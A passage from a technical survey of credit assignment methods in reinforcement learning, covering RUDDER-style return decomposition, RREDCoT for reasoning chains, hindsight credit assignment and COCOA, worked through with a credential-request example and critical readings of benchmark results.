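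The benchmark results for these methods are now mainly of historical interest. All used MuJoCo, a simulator of walking and running robots, with the reward withheld until the end of the episode. Ren and colleagues found that their method generally beat IRCR and RUDDER. In 2023, Diaster beat RUDDER on all seven tasks and learned faster than IRCR and Ren and colleagues' method on most of them. It did best with one or five cuts and badly with a cut at every step, which is ordinary regression. The return in these tasks was a sum of rewards for individual steps, mostly for moving forward, so the experiments suited regression. They did not test whether a method could find one decisive action among many useless ones.

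Knowledge from outside the data can also break a tie. In *Skill-Latent Rewards* (Shoaeinaeini and Harrison, 2026), a language model divides a task into subgoals, such as picking up a key and opening a door, and writes a reward formula for each. A RUDDER-style predictor then uses these formulas instead of raw states. This method learned faster than RUDDER on small grid-world tasks. A language model might well identify copying files to an unused folder as pointless, but the credit would then depend on the model's judgement as well as on what happened.

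### RREDCoT: forecasts from a reference answer

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers. RREDCoT (reward redistribution for chain of thoughts), published in June 2026, divides this chain into segments and applies RUDDER's optimal redistribution to them.

Reasoning text makes the theory simpler. The state is the question plus everything written so far, so adding a segment leads to exactly one next state. The action value of writing the segment is therefore the value of the longer text, and RUDDER's difference between action values becomes

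V(text after the segment) − V(text before the segment)

This is the segment's advantage. If the model restates the question and its chance of success stays the same, the segment gets zero.

The direct way to estimate these values is to stop at each segment, let the model finish the answer many times, and count the successes. In the developers' test on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, 20 completions at each of up to 40 stopping points took about 80 GPU-hours. RREDCoT instead places a reference solution and answer after the unfinished text and computes the probability the model assigns to them. This requires no new generation and took about 0.3 GPU-hours. A segment's credit comes from the change in the logarithm of that probability. These scores correlated fairly well with those from repeated completions, especially towards the end of the text.

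The value estimate is too low whenever the model could succeed by a route that the reference solution omits. A segment that starts a different but valid proof may make the reference solution less probable and so lose credit. The reference can also be wrong. In one training set, the developers found incorrect answers for almost all the questions that were labelled "hard" but looked easy and had no worked solution.

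In the larger experiment, the developers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 500 steps, with up to 25,000 tokens per answer, and sampled eight answers to each test question:

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | RREDCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.2% | 85.0% | 90.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 42.9% | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| AIME 2026 | 26.7% | 44.2% | 47.5% |
| Minerva | 90.6% | 91.5% | 93.5% |
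| MATH-500 | 78.1% | 80.4% | 82.3% |

GRPO gained an average of 10.7 percentage points, and RREDCoT added another 2.3. That difference is small for a comparison with one figure per method and no spread over repeated runs. Each AIME exam has 30 questions, so with eight answers per question, RREDCoT got 14 more answers right than GRPO in 2024, four fewer in 2025 and eight more in 2026.

RREDCoT also used 1.5 to 2 times as much computing power as GRPO, which could have trained for longer with the same amount. RREDCoT had access to reference solutions and appears to have used their probability to set the overall reward, while GRPO used ordinary answer checks. Part of the gain may therefore come from the extra information rather than the redistribution.

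A smaller experiment used no references and instead measured how each segment changed the probability of the model's own final answer. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model did better than published models trained by GRPO on three benchmarks and worse on two. The largest difference was 80% against 72.5% on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, which amounts to three questions.

RREDCoT's rule for turning changes in probability into weights also affects how much credit useless steps get. The smaller experiment used a softmax, which makes every weight positive. This rule would give the request 62% of the credit and the copying 38% in the credential example, where the forecast goes from 0.5 to 0.8 and stays there. The larger experiment divided each change by the sum of the changes' absolute values, which would give the copying no credit. However, these weights add up to 1, as return equivalence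 requires, only if none of them is negative. They also multiply the credit for the whole answer, so a segment that raised the forecast would get most of the blame if the answer still failed.

*Step Potential Advantage Estimation* (2026) describes a related method that interrupts the reasoning to test how confident the model is and how correct its current answer is. The method identifies "over-checking", in which a model keeps verifying an answer it has already found. Over-checking is close to an incidental habit. Training with this method made answers shorter and more accurate. The test needs answers in a fixed format, and the experiments covered only mathematics.

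### Tool outputs bring luck back in

An agent that calls tools doesn't control their replies. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) proves that each change in an exact forecast splits into the effect of the action and the effect of the tool's reply.

Suppose a server grants three out of four credential requests, and the agent always succeeds with the credential but succeeds only one time in five without it. Sending the request raises the forecast probability of success from 0.5 to 0.8. The server's reply then raises it to 1 or lowers it to 0.2. A method that compares forecasts only before and after the whole turn gives the request +0.5 when the server grants it and −0.3 when the server refuses. The average credit is still +0.3, but the credit in each episode also depends on the server's decision. Taking another forecast between the request and the reply would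 remove that noise.

*SPA-RL* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2025) adapts RUDDER's approach to language-model agents. According to Zhang, a small network scores progress from 0 to 1 after each step, and the method uses the increase as credit. The method takes very little compute to run. Unlike RREDCoT's forecast, the progress score comes from a separately trained network, so that network can learn to associate a habit with success, as RUDDER's return predictor can.

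### Counting which actions change something

Selvakumar (2026), in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, replaces the return predictor with a frequency test that marks a step as mattering or not. The method tracks each component of the state and counts how often it changes after each of two possible actions. If the component changes on a share p₀ of the n₀ steps with one action and a share p₁ of the n₁ steps with the other, the test statistic is

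z = |p₀ − p₁| / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₀ + 1/n₁))

where p is the share over all steps. If z exceeds 4, the method concludes that the action controls the component. It sets aside components that never change and clocks that change on nearly every step, and treats the rest as noise. It then "bookmarks" the situations in which a controlled component has changed before.

The test checks whether an action changes the state, not whether it changes the reward. If a folder's contents changed on all 50 steps with copying and on none of the 50 steps without it, z would be 10, so the method would bookmark the copying. It would miss an action that affected the reward without immediately changing a recorded component.

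A second stage must test whether a bookmarked choice affects the return. The agent takes each action at least 60 times in each bookmarked situation and compares the average returns, ignoring the noise components. This forced variation separates effects that regression cannot. With 60 tries of each action, the request's effect of 0.6 would be about eight standard errors from zero. Copying would have no real effect, but the comparison counts a difference of two standard errors as real, and about one useless choice in 20 would reach that by luck on a single check. The agent would then make the favoured choice almost every time.

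Selvakumar compared bookmarking with RUDDER on a version of the watch-repair problem that Arjona-Medina and colleagues use as an illustration. The agent sees one of four brands and decides whether to repair the watch, and the result arrives 50 steps later. Over 20 runs, bookmarking needed an average of 1,532 episodes to make 95% of its decisions correctly, while RUDDER needed 3,327. In every run, the frequency test identified the one component that the agent controlled.

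Nineteen of the 20 bookmarking runs finished between 1,196 and 1,221 episodes, and the other took 7,757. The narrow range probably reflects the schedule more than how quickly bookmarking found the decision, because trying two actions 60 times for each of four brands takes at least 480 episodes, and the 95% criterion used an average over the last 750. The experiment also had no baseline that only averaged the returns for each brand and action, which is most of what bookmarking does once it has found the decision.

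Counting works when the state has a few fully observed components, there are few actions and the same situations recur. Tool-using language-model agents rarely meet these conditions, because their observations are free text and hardly any two episodes match. For AppWorld, a benchmark of multi-step tool-use tasks, Selvakumar therefore bookmarks every turn whose tool call changes the environment. The algorithm gives more weight to the bookmarked turns whose outputs most resemble the final observation, and multiplies the episode's credit by those weights.

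With one training run per method, the success rate at the last step was 45.8%, against 35.4% for uniform credit. If each figure comes from the 48 episodes in the training log, the difference is five episodes, or about one standard error. Selvakumar presents the result only as a demonstration. The rule that replaces counting is also poorly suited to separating acquisitions from habits. It would bookmark copying files to an unused folder, because that changes the environment, but not looking up a password, which only reads from it.

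## Hindsight credit assignment: asking how likely an action was, given the result

Return decomposition measures how the forecast of the return changes after each action. Hindsight credit assignment, which Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts from the result and compares how often the agent takes an action in general with how often it took that action in episodes with that result. If the two frequencies are equal, the action did not affect the chance of that result and gets no credit for it.

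### The hindsight ratio

In 100 typical episodes of the credential example, the agent requests the credential 50 times and succeeds in 40 of those episodes. It also succeeds in 10 of the other 50. The policy requests the credential half the time, but 40 of the 50 successful episodes contain a request, a share of 0.8.

That 0.8 is a value of the hindsight distribution, h, which gives the probability that the agent took an action in a state, given what happened later. By Bayes' rule,

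h(a | s, outcome) = π(a | s) × P(outcome | s, a) / P(outcome | s)

Dividing both sides by π gives the hindsight ratio:

h(a | s, outcome) / π(a | s) = P(outcome | s, a) / P(outcome | s)

The right-hand side is the factor by which the action changes the probability of the outcome. Requesting the credential raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8, so the ratio for a success is 1.6. If the agent doesn't request it, the ratio for a success is 0.4. After a request, the agent's policy copies the files half the time, and the agent copies them in half of its successes and half of its failures, so copying has a ratio of 1 for either outcome.

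When the reward is either 0 or 1, the value of an action is V(s) times the action's ratio for a success. For the request, this gives 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8, which is the correct value. *TreeHCA* (Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to rank the possible next turns of a language-model agent.

### Conditioning on a later state

Harutyunyan and colleagues developed two forms of the method, which differ in what they treat as the outcome. In the state form, the outcome is a state that the agent reaches later. Theorem 1 of the 2019 paper gives the action value as

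Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ Σₖ γᵏ × hₖ(a | s, Sₖ) / π(a | s) × Rₖ ]

where r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, Sₖ is the state k steps later and Rₖ is the reward there. The proof starts from the usual definition of Q, which weights each future state by the probability of reaching it after a. By Bayes' rule, that probability equals the probability of reaching the state under the policy, times the hindsight ratio. After this substitution, the average runs over all the episodes that pass through s, including those in which the agent did something else there.

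An ordinary estimate of an action's value uses only episodes that contain the action, whereas the state form can use every episode to update the estimate for every action. Suppose the final state in the credential example records only whether the task succeeded. After any success, the estimated value is 1.6 for requesting the credential and 0.4 for not requesting it, whichever the agent did. After a failure, both are 0. Half the episodes succeed, so the estimates average 0.8 and 0.2, which are the correct values. Updating on a success without the credential therefore still makes the agent more likely to request it.

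Using every episode also reduces noise. With one adjustable parameter for the log-odds of requesting, the average gradient is 0.15 under both uniform credit and the state form. The standard deviation across episodes is 0.20 under uniform credit and 0.15 under the state form.

To estimate the advantage, the method subtracts 1 from each ratio, so any reward whose ratio is 1 drops out of the calculation. This removes noise from events the action could not influence. But if each state records every past action, the state form does no better than REINFORCE. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, which introduced counterfactual contribution analysis (COCOA).

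### Conditioning on the return

The return form uses the return, Z, as the outcome. The value V(s) is the sum of every possible return z times its probability, P(z | s). Bayes' rule gives

P(z | s) = P(z | s, a) × π(a | s) / h(a | s, z)

Substituting this into the sum gives Theorem 2, which expresses V(s) as the average of Z × π/h over episodes in which the agent took action a. The action value is the average of Z over the same episodes, so the advantage is the average of

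(1 − π(a | s) / h(a | s, Z)) × Z

This quantity is the credit for the action taken. In the credential example, with exact probabilities, it comes to:

| Choice | Result | π | h | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | Success | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.375 |
| Requests | Failure | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Does not request | Success | 0.5 | 0.2 | −1.5 |
| Does not request | Failure | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Copies, or does not copy | Either | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

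A request succeeds 80% of the time, so its average credit is 0.8 × 0.375 = +0.3, which is its true advantage. Not requesting has an average credit of 0.2 × −1.5 = −0.3, also its true advantage. Copying gets zero credit in every episode, so its estimate has no noise.

The request itself is slightly harder to learn than under uniform credit, because the standard deviation of the gradient is 0.22 instead of 0.20. Much of that noise comes from the rare value of −1.5. Failures also contribute nothing to the gradient, because the method multiplies by their return of 0, so an agent that rarely succeeds gets few useful updates.

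Regression split the credit evenly when the agent copied the files if and only if it requested the credential. The return form can also separate these two actions, provided the state at step 2 includes the request. After a request, π and h are then both 1 for copying, so copying gets zero credit. If the state omits the request, copying has π = 0.5 and h = 0.8 in a success, and it gets the same +0.375 as the request. For language-model agents, the state usually includes the request because their context contains their earlier actions.

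### Returns that an action cannot produce

Theorem 2 requires every return possible from the state to be possible after the action in question. Otherwise h is zero for some returns, and the average over episodes with that action leaves those returns out.

Suppose action 1 always returns 1, action 0 always returns 0, and the policy picks each half the time. The value of the state is 0.5, so the true advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. Action 1 gets (1 − 0.5/1) × 1 = +0.5, which is correct, but action 0 gets (1 − 0.5/1) × 0 = 0 instead of −0.5. The average gradient therefore points in the right direction but is half its true size. This fraction shrinks as the policy improves, falling to a tenth when the agent picks action 1 nine times in ten.

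With other rewards, the agent can stop improving. Suppose the two actions return 2 and 1, and the agent picks the better one with probability p. The better action then gets credit 2(1 − p) and the worse one gets p. These are equal when p is 2/3. Above that, the worse action gets more credit, so the update lowers p on average, and the agent settles on choosing the worse action a third of the time.

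In 2019, Harutyunyan and colleagues described Z × π/h as a baseline and stated in Proposition 1 that it "does not introduce any bias". Their proof relies on Theorem 2 and so needs the same condition, which they did not restate in the proposition. In 2023, Meulemans and colleagues pointed out in an appendix that the return form is biased in many relevant environments, even with an exact h. In their example, the policy picks an action with reward 1 with probability 2/3 and an action with reward −2 with probability 1/3. The true advantages are 1 and −2, but the formula gives 1/3 and −4/3.

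The original credential example meets the condition, because the agent can succeed or fail with or without the credential. But if the task were impossible without the credential, never requesting it would always return 0 and would get no negative credit. The average gradient for requesting would again be half its true size. The return form is therefore weakest when the agent must acquire something to succeed.

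The condition applies only because this formula puts h in the denominator. An appendix to the 2019 paper also proves that

Q(s, a) = E[ Z × h(a | s, Z) / π(a | s) ]

with the average taken over all episodes from s. This needs only π to be above zero, since an action that cannot produce a return simply has a ratio of zero for it. Meulemans and colleagues built an estimator of this kind, which gives every available action a credit of (h/π − 1) × Z, and proved it unbiased. In the case with returns of 1 and 0, each episode that returns 1 gives +1 to action 1 and −1 to action 0, and these average to the correct +0.5 and −0.5.

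Meulemans and colleagues tested the methods on a task in which the agent picks up a key, collects apples of varying value for about 100 steps, and then opens a door to a treasure. The unbiased version was still very noisy, because the return combines the rewards from the apples and the treasure. The original state and return forms did barely better than REINFORCE, even with exact probabilities.

### Learning h as a classifier

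To estimate h, Harutyunyan and colleagues train a classifier that receives a state and a later outcome and predicts which action the agent took. After each episode, the state form pairs every step with every later state, so an episode of 100 steps provides about 5,000 training examples. The return form sorts returns into a few bins and provides one example per step. It was sensitive to the number of bins.

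Learning the classifier is easier than learning a model of the environment, because the classifier only has to predict which of the available actions was taken, rather than entire future states. Harutyunyan and colleagues also prove a version of Theorem 1 in which h ignores how many steps it took to reach the later state, which makes h easier to learn.

Estimated credit is noisier than the exact figures in the table. Suppose the classifier's estimate for copying comes from 16 successes that followed a request. If ten of them contain the copying, the estimated h is 0.625, and each copy gets +0.2 while each decision not to copy gets −0.33. Ten or more will contain it about 23% of the time, which is also how often copying looked useful under uniform credit with 16 episodes. A classifier can do better by using many more episodes, but h depends on the policy, so older episodes become misleading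 as the policy changes.

If the agent now copies the files 60% of the time but the classifier h still gives 50%, copying gets 1 − 0.6/0.5 = −0.2 in a success, and not copying gets +0.2. An outdated h therefore pushes a useless action back towards its old frequency, and it would hold back a useful change in the same way.

The practical version of the state form avoids waiting for the end of the episode. It stops after a fixed number of steps and uses an estimated value for the rest, multiplied by a hindsight ratio. Meulemans and colleagues found an error in the 2019 proof for this version and could not find a simple fix. The proof assumes that the time at which the agent reached a state gives no information about its earlier action beyond what the state itself gives, which is not generally true. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) still presents a formula of this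 kind as unbiased.

### Three diagnostic tasks

Harutyunyan and colleagues compared both forms with an ordinary policy gradient method, which used a learned value function as its baseline, on three very small tasks. They trained h alongside the policy and averaged each result over 100 runs.

The first task, Shortcut, is a chain of states with a reward of 1 at the end and a penalty of 1 for each step. In every state, one action jumps straight to the end and the other moves one state along. The agent also has a 10% chance of jumping to the end whatever it does. On a chain of five states, the state form learned to take the shortcut sooner than the ordinary method did, because it updated actions that the agent had not taken. This helps when the policy rarely takes the shortcut, since every episode that reaches the end still provides evidence about the shortcut's value.

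In Delayed Effect, the first choice determines whether the episode ends with a reward or a penalty. The states in between look identical and give random rewards. The state form performed best as the noise in these rewards increased, because it could ignore rewards that the first choice did not affect. The return form did no better than the ordinary method, because the noise was part of the return and the classifier had to model it.

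In the third task, Ambiguous Bandit, the agent chooses once between two actions. Each action usually leads to its own state but sometimes to the other action's state, and the two states give noisy rewards averaging 1 and 2. Both forms beat the ordinary method when the agent could see which state it had reached. When the researchers hid the state, the state form lost its advantage because it had nothing informative to condition on, but the return form still beat the ordinary method.

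In one version of Delayed Effect, the state form learned even though in theory it should not have. The agent counted rewards for only three steps, which ended among the identical states, and used an estimated value for the rest. Those states reveal nothing about the first choice, so an exact h would equal π and the first choice would get no credit. Harutyunyan and colleagues explain that the classifier changed faster than the policy and so exaggerated the policy's current preference. If the agent favoured the bad action, h was above π for that action and the estimated value was negative, which together discouraged the action. The effect persisted with other learning rates and starting points, but it depends on errors in h that happen to help learning.

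Schubert's master's thesis, *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022), tested the state form on a simplified game of Pong and on harder versions of Shortcut and Delayed Effect, with more states and actions. The classifier used to estimate h could not adapt quickly enough as the policy changed. With an exact h, the method significantly outperformed the baseline on every task, so the problem was the estimate of h rather than the formula. Training the classifier on extra episodes from a different policy could make it worse.

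### Atari games

Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the state form to Atari games, using neural networks for both the policy and the classifier. Their first version barely learned because the classifier trained too slowly, and the policy could not improve until the classifier had learned something useful.

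Negative returns caused a worse failure. Before the classifier has learned to use the later state, the update pulls the policy towards the classifier's predictions when the return is positive and pushes it away from them when the return is negative. A run of negative returns therefore drives the policy towards always taking the action to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability. The policy collapsed in this way in Pong, where losing a point gives a reward of −1.

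Alipov and colleagues made three main changes:

- They built the policy into the classifier, so that h equals π times a learned factor, rescaled to add up to 1. The factor starts close to 1, so at first no action gets much credit or blame, and h follows the policy as it changes.
- They replaced each reward with the reward plus the change in estimated value at that step. These adjusted rewards average zero, which prevents long runs of negative returns and reduces noise.
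- In some experiments, they capped h at three times π to limit the updates to actions that the agent had not taken.

Building the policy into the classifier matters for incidental habits, because an action then gets no credit until the classifier detects evidence that it affected the outcome. If the agent starts copying the files 60% of the time, h moves to 60% immediately and the credit stays at zero. Schubert also found that this change helped the classifier keep up with the policy.

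The modified method was trained on 32 games, with three runs per game. Compared with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard policy gradient method, it had a better final score in 10 games, a similar score in 8 and a worse score in 12. In the other two, Asteroids and Atlantis, it never improved on random play. These counts include the versions with and without the cap. The method did not improve on A2C overall, though some of its gains were large. In the shooting-gallery game Carnival, it learned to aim at a hidden, high-scoring windmill, while A2C used its bullets on easy targets.

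The classifier mostly learned to credit the last few actions before a reward and ignore earlier ones. This is close to the much simpler rule of counting rewards only within a fixed number of steps. In StarGunner, A2C with a five-step limit matched the new method. In BeamRider, none of the four limits Alipov and colleagues tried did as well, which suggests that the classifier had learned something more useful there.

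In BeamRider, the classifier also gave credit to useless actions. Three steps before a shot hit its target, it credited every action that kept the ship where it was. The later screen showed the ship's position as well as the explosion, so staying still made that exact screen more likely even though it did not cause the hit. Alipov and colleagues suspect that the same problem caused the poor results in Breakout and DemonAttack, where the position of the player's paddle or cannon is the easiest clue to the action taken.

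### Hindsight-DICE

In *Hindsight-DICE*, Velu, Vaidyanath and Arumugam (2023) went back to the return form and combined it with PPO. They found that the ratio π/h was unstable, because a small estimate of h makes it very large. Limiting the ratio to between 0 and 1 made training more stable but slowed it down.

The limit also removes half of the signal in the credential example. In a successful episode, not requesting the credential has a ratio of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The limit reduces this ratio to 1, which raises the action's credit from −1.5 to 0. With the limit, no action in a successful episode can get negative credit.

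H-DICE, the method that Velu and colleagues propose, avoids the division by training another network, φ, to minimise

½ E₁[φ²] − E₂[φ]

where E₁ and E₂ are averages over two different distributions. The minimum is the ratio of the second distribution to the first. With suitable distributions, φ multiplied by the probability of the observed return gives an estimate of π/h. The method has to train three networks besides the policy: a classifier for h, a predictor of the return's distribution, and φ.

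The tests withheld all rewards until the end of the episode. H-DICE learned faster and scored higher than PPO in two grid worlds, a lunar landing task and on two of the four simulated robots, and did about as well on the other two. Each result is an average of only three runs. With the normal, immediate rewards, H-DICE was much slower than PPO on the one robot that Velu and colleagues tested this way.

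It is doubtful that better credit assignment explains these gains. Velu and colleagues examined one grid-world state, in which moving left leads into a fire and moving right leads to a diamond. The trained policy moves left 0.2% of the time and right 84.5% of the time. For two possible returns, the networks gave these figures:

| Return | Action | h | Direct ratio, π/h | H-DICE ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
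| −100 | Left | 0.349 | 0.006 | 0.139 |
| −100 | Right | 0.210 | 4.019 | 0.139 |
| 69 | Left | 0.163 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| 69 | Right | 0.434 | 1.949 | 0.014 |

In this state, the H-DICE ratios are almost the same for both actions. Each action would get 86% of a return of −100 as credit, and about 99% of a return of 69. Velu and colleagues argue that H-DICE keeps the trends of the direct ratio with less variation, but acknowledge that it fails to do so for the left action.

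The classifier also looks inaccurate. Averaged over all returns, h must equal π, but for moving right h is far below 0.845 at both returns. An accurate classifier could produce these values only if both returns are rare. If they are not, some of the instability came from a poorly trained classifier.

Velu and colleagues expect H-DICE to struggle when the return can only be 0 or 1, as it often is for language-model agents, because such returns give the classifier little variety to learn from. Language models also have far more possible actions than an Atari game. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) notes that a precise h for each token would require either many alternative continuations of the same text or an additional model, and uses the hindsight ratio only as a target for analysis. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* simulates h without a trained classifier,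 by adding the outcome to the language model's prompt.

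## Counterfactual contribution analysis: measuring contribution to the reward, not the state

The state form of hindsight credit assignment credits an action for making a particular later state more likely. That state may include details unrelated to the reward, such as a ship's position on the screen or the files in a folder, so an action that changed only those details also gets credit. Counterfactual contribution analysis (COCOA) instead measures an action's effect on the reward itself. Meulemans and colleagues ask whether the agent would still have received the reward if it had taken another action.

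### Rewarding outcomes and contribution coefficients

COCOA needs a description of each rewarded event, which Meulemans and colleagues call the rewarding outcome, U. The description is based on the state, action and reward at the step where the event happens. It can be as detailed as the whole state, as brief as the size of the reward, or something in between, such as "opened the treasure chest".

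The contribution coefficient measures how much action a, taken in state s, changes the expected number of times that outcome u occurs later:

w(s, a, u) = (expected occurrences of u after a in s) / (expected occurrences of u after s) − 1

The denominator averages over the actions that the policy might take in s. If an agent collects four apples on average from some state, and five if it first turns left, then turning left has a coefficient of 5/4 − 1 = +0.25 for apples. A coefficient of zero means that the action made no difference, and −1 means that it ruled the outcome out. By Bayes' rule, the coefficient is also the hindsight ratio minus 1:

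w(s, a, u) = h(a | s, u) / π(a | s) − 1

COCOA then estimates the policy gradient from an episode as

Σₜ [ ∇ log π(Aₜ | Sₜ) Rₜ + Σₐ ∇π(a | Sₜ) Σₖ≥₁ w(Sₜ, a, Uₜ₊ₖ) Rₜ₊ₖ ]

The first term treats the reward that arrives with the action as REINFORCE does. The second multiplies each later reward by a coefficient for every available action, including those the agent did not take. Like the discount factor in ordinary methods, the coefficient sets how much a later reward counts, but it depends on what the action changed instead of how long ago the action happened.

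If U is the whole state, the formula is almost the same as Harutyunyan and colleagues' state form, but it doesn't need a learned model of immediate rewards. Meulemans and colleagues call this version HCA+ and found that it performed as well as the original.

### What the description has to include

Theorem 1 of the COCOA paper states that the gradient estimate is correct on average if the coefficients are exact and the description U is "fully predictive" of the reward. U is fully predictive if, once it is known, the earlier state and action and the time between the action and the reward give no further information about the reward.

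To see why, consider the expected future reward after action a. It is the sum, over outcomes, of each outcome's expected number of occurrences after a times its average reward. The expected number after a is the policy's usual number times 1 + w. This sum accounts for the action's whole effect as long as each outcome has the same average reward whatever the agent did earlier. If an action could change the reward without changing the outcome's description, the sum would miss that part of its effect.

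A description can therefore be too brief. If it recorded only that the episode had ended, every action would have a coefficient of zero, because every episode ends. This would remove the noise, but the agent would learn nothing. Using the reward itself as the description always meets the condition, because no other description can predict the reward better.

COCOA also assigns credit correctly when the agent must acquire something to succeed, whereas the return form of hindsight credit assignment does not. Suppose the task in the credential example is impossible without the credential, so that 40% of episodes succeed. For a success, the coefficient is +1 for requesting the credential and −1 for not requesting it. Averaged over all episodes, these give +0.4 and −0.4, which are the true advantages.

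### Spurious contributions

Suppose the reward in the original credential example arrives one step after the agent chooses whether to copy the files. If the final state shows whether the folder contains copies, it reveals what the agent did at step 2. In a success with copies, h is 1 for copying and π is 0.5, so copying has a coefficient of 1/0.5 − 1 = +1. In a success without copies, h is 0 and the coefficient is −1. The two cases are equally common, so the coefficients average to zero, but each success still produces a large update for a choice that didn't affect the reward. Meulemans and colleagues call such contributions spurious.

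If U is the reward, the folder's contents no longer affect the coefficients. The agent copies files in half of its successes, as it does in general, so copying has a coefficient of 0 in every episode. Requesting the credential has a coefficient of 0.8/0.5 − 1 = +0.6 for a success. Half the episodes succeed and a failure has a reward of 0, so its average credit is +0.3.

With one adjustable parameter for the log-odds of each choice, the gradient estimates in a single episode have these averages and standard deviations:

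| Description of the outcome | Request: average | Request: standard deviation | Copying: average | Copying: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result and both choices | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Result and copied files | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Reward only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform credit, for comparison | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.25 |

Using the state that records both choices is worse than assigning uniform credit, because it gives the same estimates as REINFORCE without a baseline. Proposition 2 of the COCOA paper proves this equivalence in general. If every sequence of actions leads to a different state, the later state reveals every earlier action. The action the agent took then has h = 1, the alternatives have h = 0, and the estimator becomes REINFORCE. Every past action looks necessary because the agent could not have reached that exact state without it.

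Few environments meet the condition of Proposition 2 exactly, but many come close. Meulemans and colleagues give the example of a keyboard player, for whom a slightly different finger position produces a different state but the same note. State-based credit would treat the exact position as important. The problem is worse for agents that see only part of their environment, because they usually keep a summary of everything that has happened, and their earlier actions can be read from it.

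A language-model agent is an extreme case because, if its state is its full context, the state contains every action it has taken, and exact state-based hindsight credit is the same as REINFORCE. *GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a method for such agents, avoids this by conditioning on success instead of a later state.

### Why less detail means less noise

Theorem 3 puts the possible descriptions in order. It covers a simplified setting in which the only reward comes at the final step and the algorithm adjusts the policy only at the first step. Let U′ be a description that contains all the information in U and possibly more. The variances of the gradient estimates are then ordered as follows:

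reward ≤ U ≤ U′ ≤ full state ≤ REINFORCE

The proof works by repeated averaging. Averaging the REINFORCE estimates over all episodes that end in the same state gives the state-based estimate. Averaging the state-based estimates over all states that fit description U′ gives the estimate for U′, and so on down to the reward. Each step keeps the mean and removes the variation within the group. In the credential example, averaging over successes with and without copied files cancels the +1 and the −1.

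Another theorem in the paper shows that each term of the update acts to make the observed outcome more frequent, in proportion to its reward. If the outcome is defined as "success", the update reinforces anything that leads to success, but if it is defined as "success with copied files", the update also reinforces copying, at the expense of successes without copies. A later success without copies has the opposite effect. A small batch may contain more of one kind of success than the other, so an agent that learns from it can strengthen a habit of copying, or of not copying, by chance.

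To test the ordering outside the simplified setting, Meulemans and colleagues built random decision trees with six actions at each node, a depth of four, and one of five reward values for each action in each state. When every path led to a different state, the state-based estimator was as noisy as REINFORCE. Its variance fell as more paths shared states. They then added useless detail to the rewards by splitting each value into 4 or 32 artificial categories, and the variance of the reward-based estimator rose towards that of the state-based one.

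The REINFORCE in Theorem 3 has no baseline, so the theorem does not guarantee that COCOA beats the usual version, which has one. Suppose two actions are equally likely, and one always leads to a final reward of 10 and the other to 11. The reward then identifies the action, and COCOA's gradient estimate is either −5 or +5.5. REINFORCE with a baseline of 10.5 gives the correct value, 0.25, every time.

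Subtracting 10.5 from both rewards before applying the coefficients would fix this. With a single final reward, subtracting any constant is safe because an action's coefficients average to zero over all possible outcomes. Subtracting a constant also removes all the noise in the credential example. If a success counts as +0.5 and a failure as −0.5, the request gets +0.3 in every episode.

### Learning the coefficients

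The exact coefficients are unknown in practice, so Meulemans and colleagues train a classifier to estimate h, as in the earlier hindsight methods. The classifier receives a rewarding outcome instead of a later state or return. They tested two versions, which describe this outcome differently. COCOA-reward uses the size of the reward. COCOA-feature uses the internal features of a small network trained to predict rewards, so it can distinguish two objects that are worth the same amount. A penalty on the network's weights encourages it to discard information that doesn't help predict the reward.

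An ordinary network performed poorly as the classifier, probably because h changes whenever the policy does. Meulemans and colleagues therefore gave the classifier the policy's current probabilities as an extra input, much as Alipov and colleagues had done for Atari games. They prove that this doesn't change the correct output, since the state already determines those probabilities.

COCOA can tolerate some error in the classifier. In one experiment, Meulemans and colleagues distorted the exact coefficients by random factors with standard deviations from 0.1% to 30%. COCOA was about as sensitive to these errors as a policy gradient method that uses estimated action values. Over a wide range of errors, it remained more accurate than the state-based estimator and REINFORCE with a value baseline.

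### A key, a hundred apples and a treasure

The main experiment used the key-to-door task, on which the older hindsight methods barely beat REINFORCE even with exact probabilities. At each step, the agent chooses one of four actions and moves forward along a one-dimensional track regardless of its choice. It can pick up a key at the first step, then passes apples to its left or right, and can finally use the key to reach a treasure behind a door.

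In the longest version, the key and the door were 100 steps apart. Each apple was worth 0.02 or 0.18 at random, and the treasure was worth 0.04. For an agent that collects every apple, the apples' total value has a standard deviation of about 0.8, 20 times the value of the treasure. REINFORCE has to estimate the effect of the key from returns that contain this noise.

The state in this task includes whether the agent has the key, because the agent needs to know this to act sensibly at the door. State-based methods therefore credit the key for the apples. If the agent picks up the key half the time, picking it up has a coefficient of +1 for every later state in which the agent holds it. An apple worth 0.18 then adds 0.18 to the credit for picking up the key, although the agent would have found the same apple without it. When the agent leaves the key behind, each apple counts against picking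 it up. These errors cancel on average, but they are much larger than the 0.04 from the treasure.

With COCOA-reward, the key has a coefficient of zero for both apple values, because apples are equally common with and without it. The treasure has a different value and never appears without the key, so the key's coefficient for it is +1.

Meulemans and colleagues first ran the methods with exact coefficients and values. COCOA-reward solved the task almost immediately, as quickly as a method that used the exact value of every action.

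Each method then had to learn its own coefficients or values. Both versions of COCOA learned from fewer episodes than every other method, including TrajCV, which was designed to reduce noise by using information from later in the episode. The state-based method beat only REINFORCE. The method based on action values lost much of its advantage because it now had to learn to predict a total that included all the apples. COCOA doesn't need that total, because it ignores any reward whose coefficient is zero.

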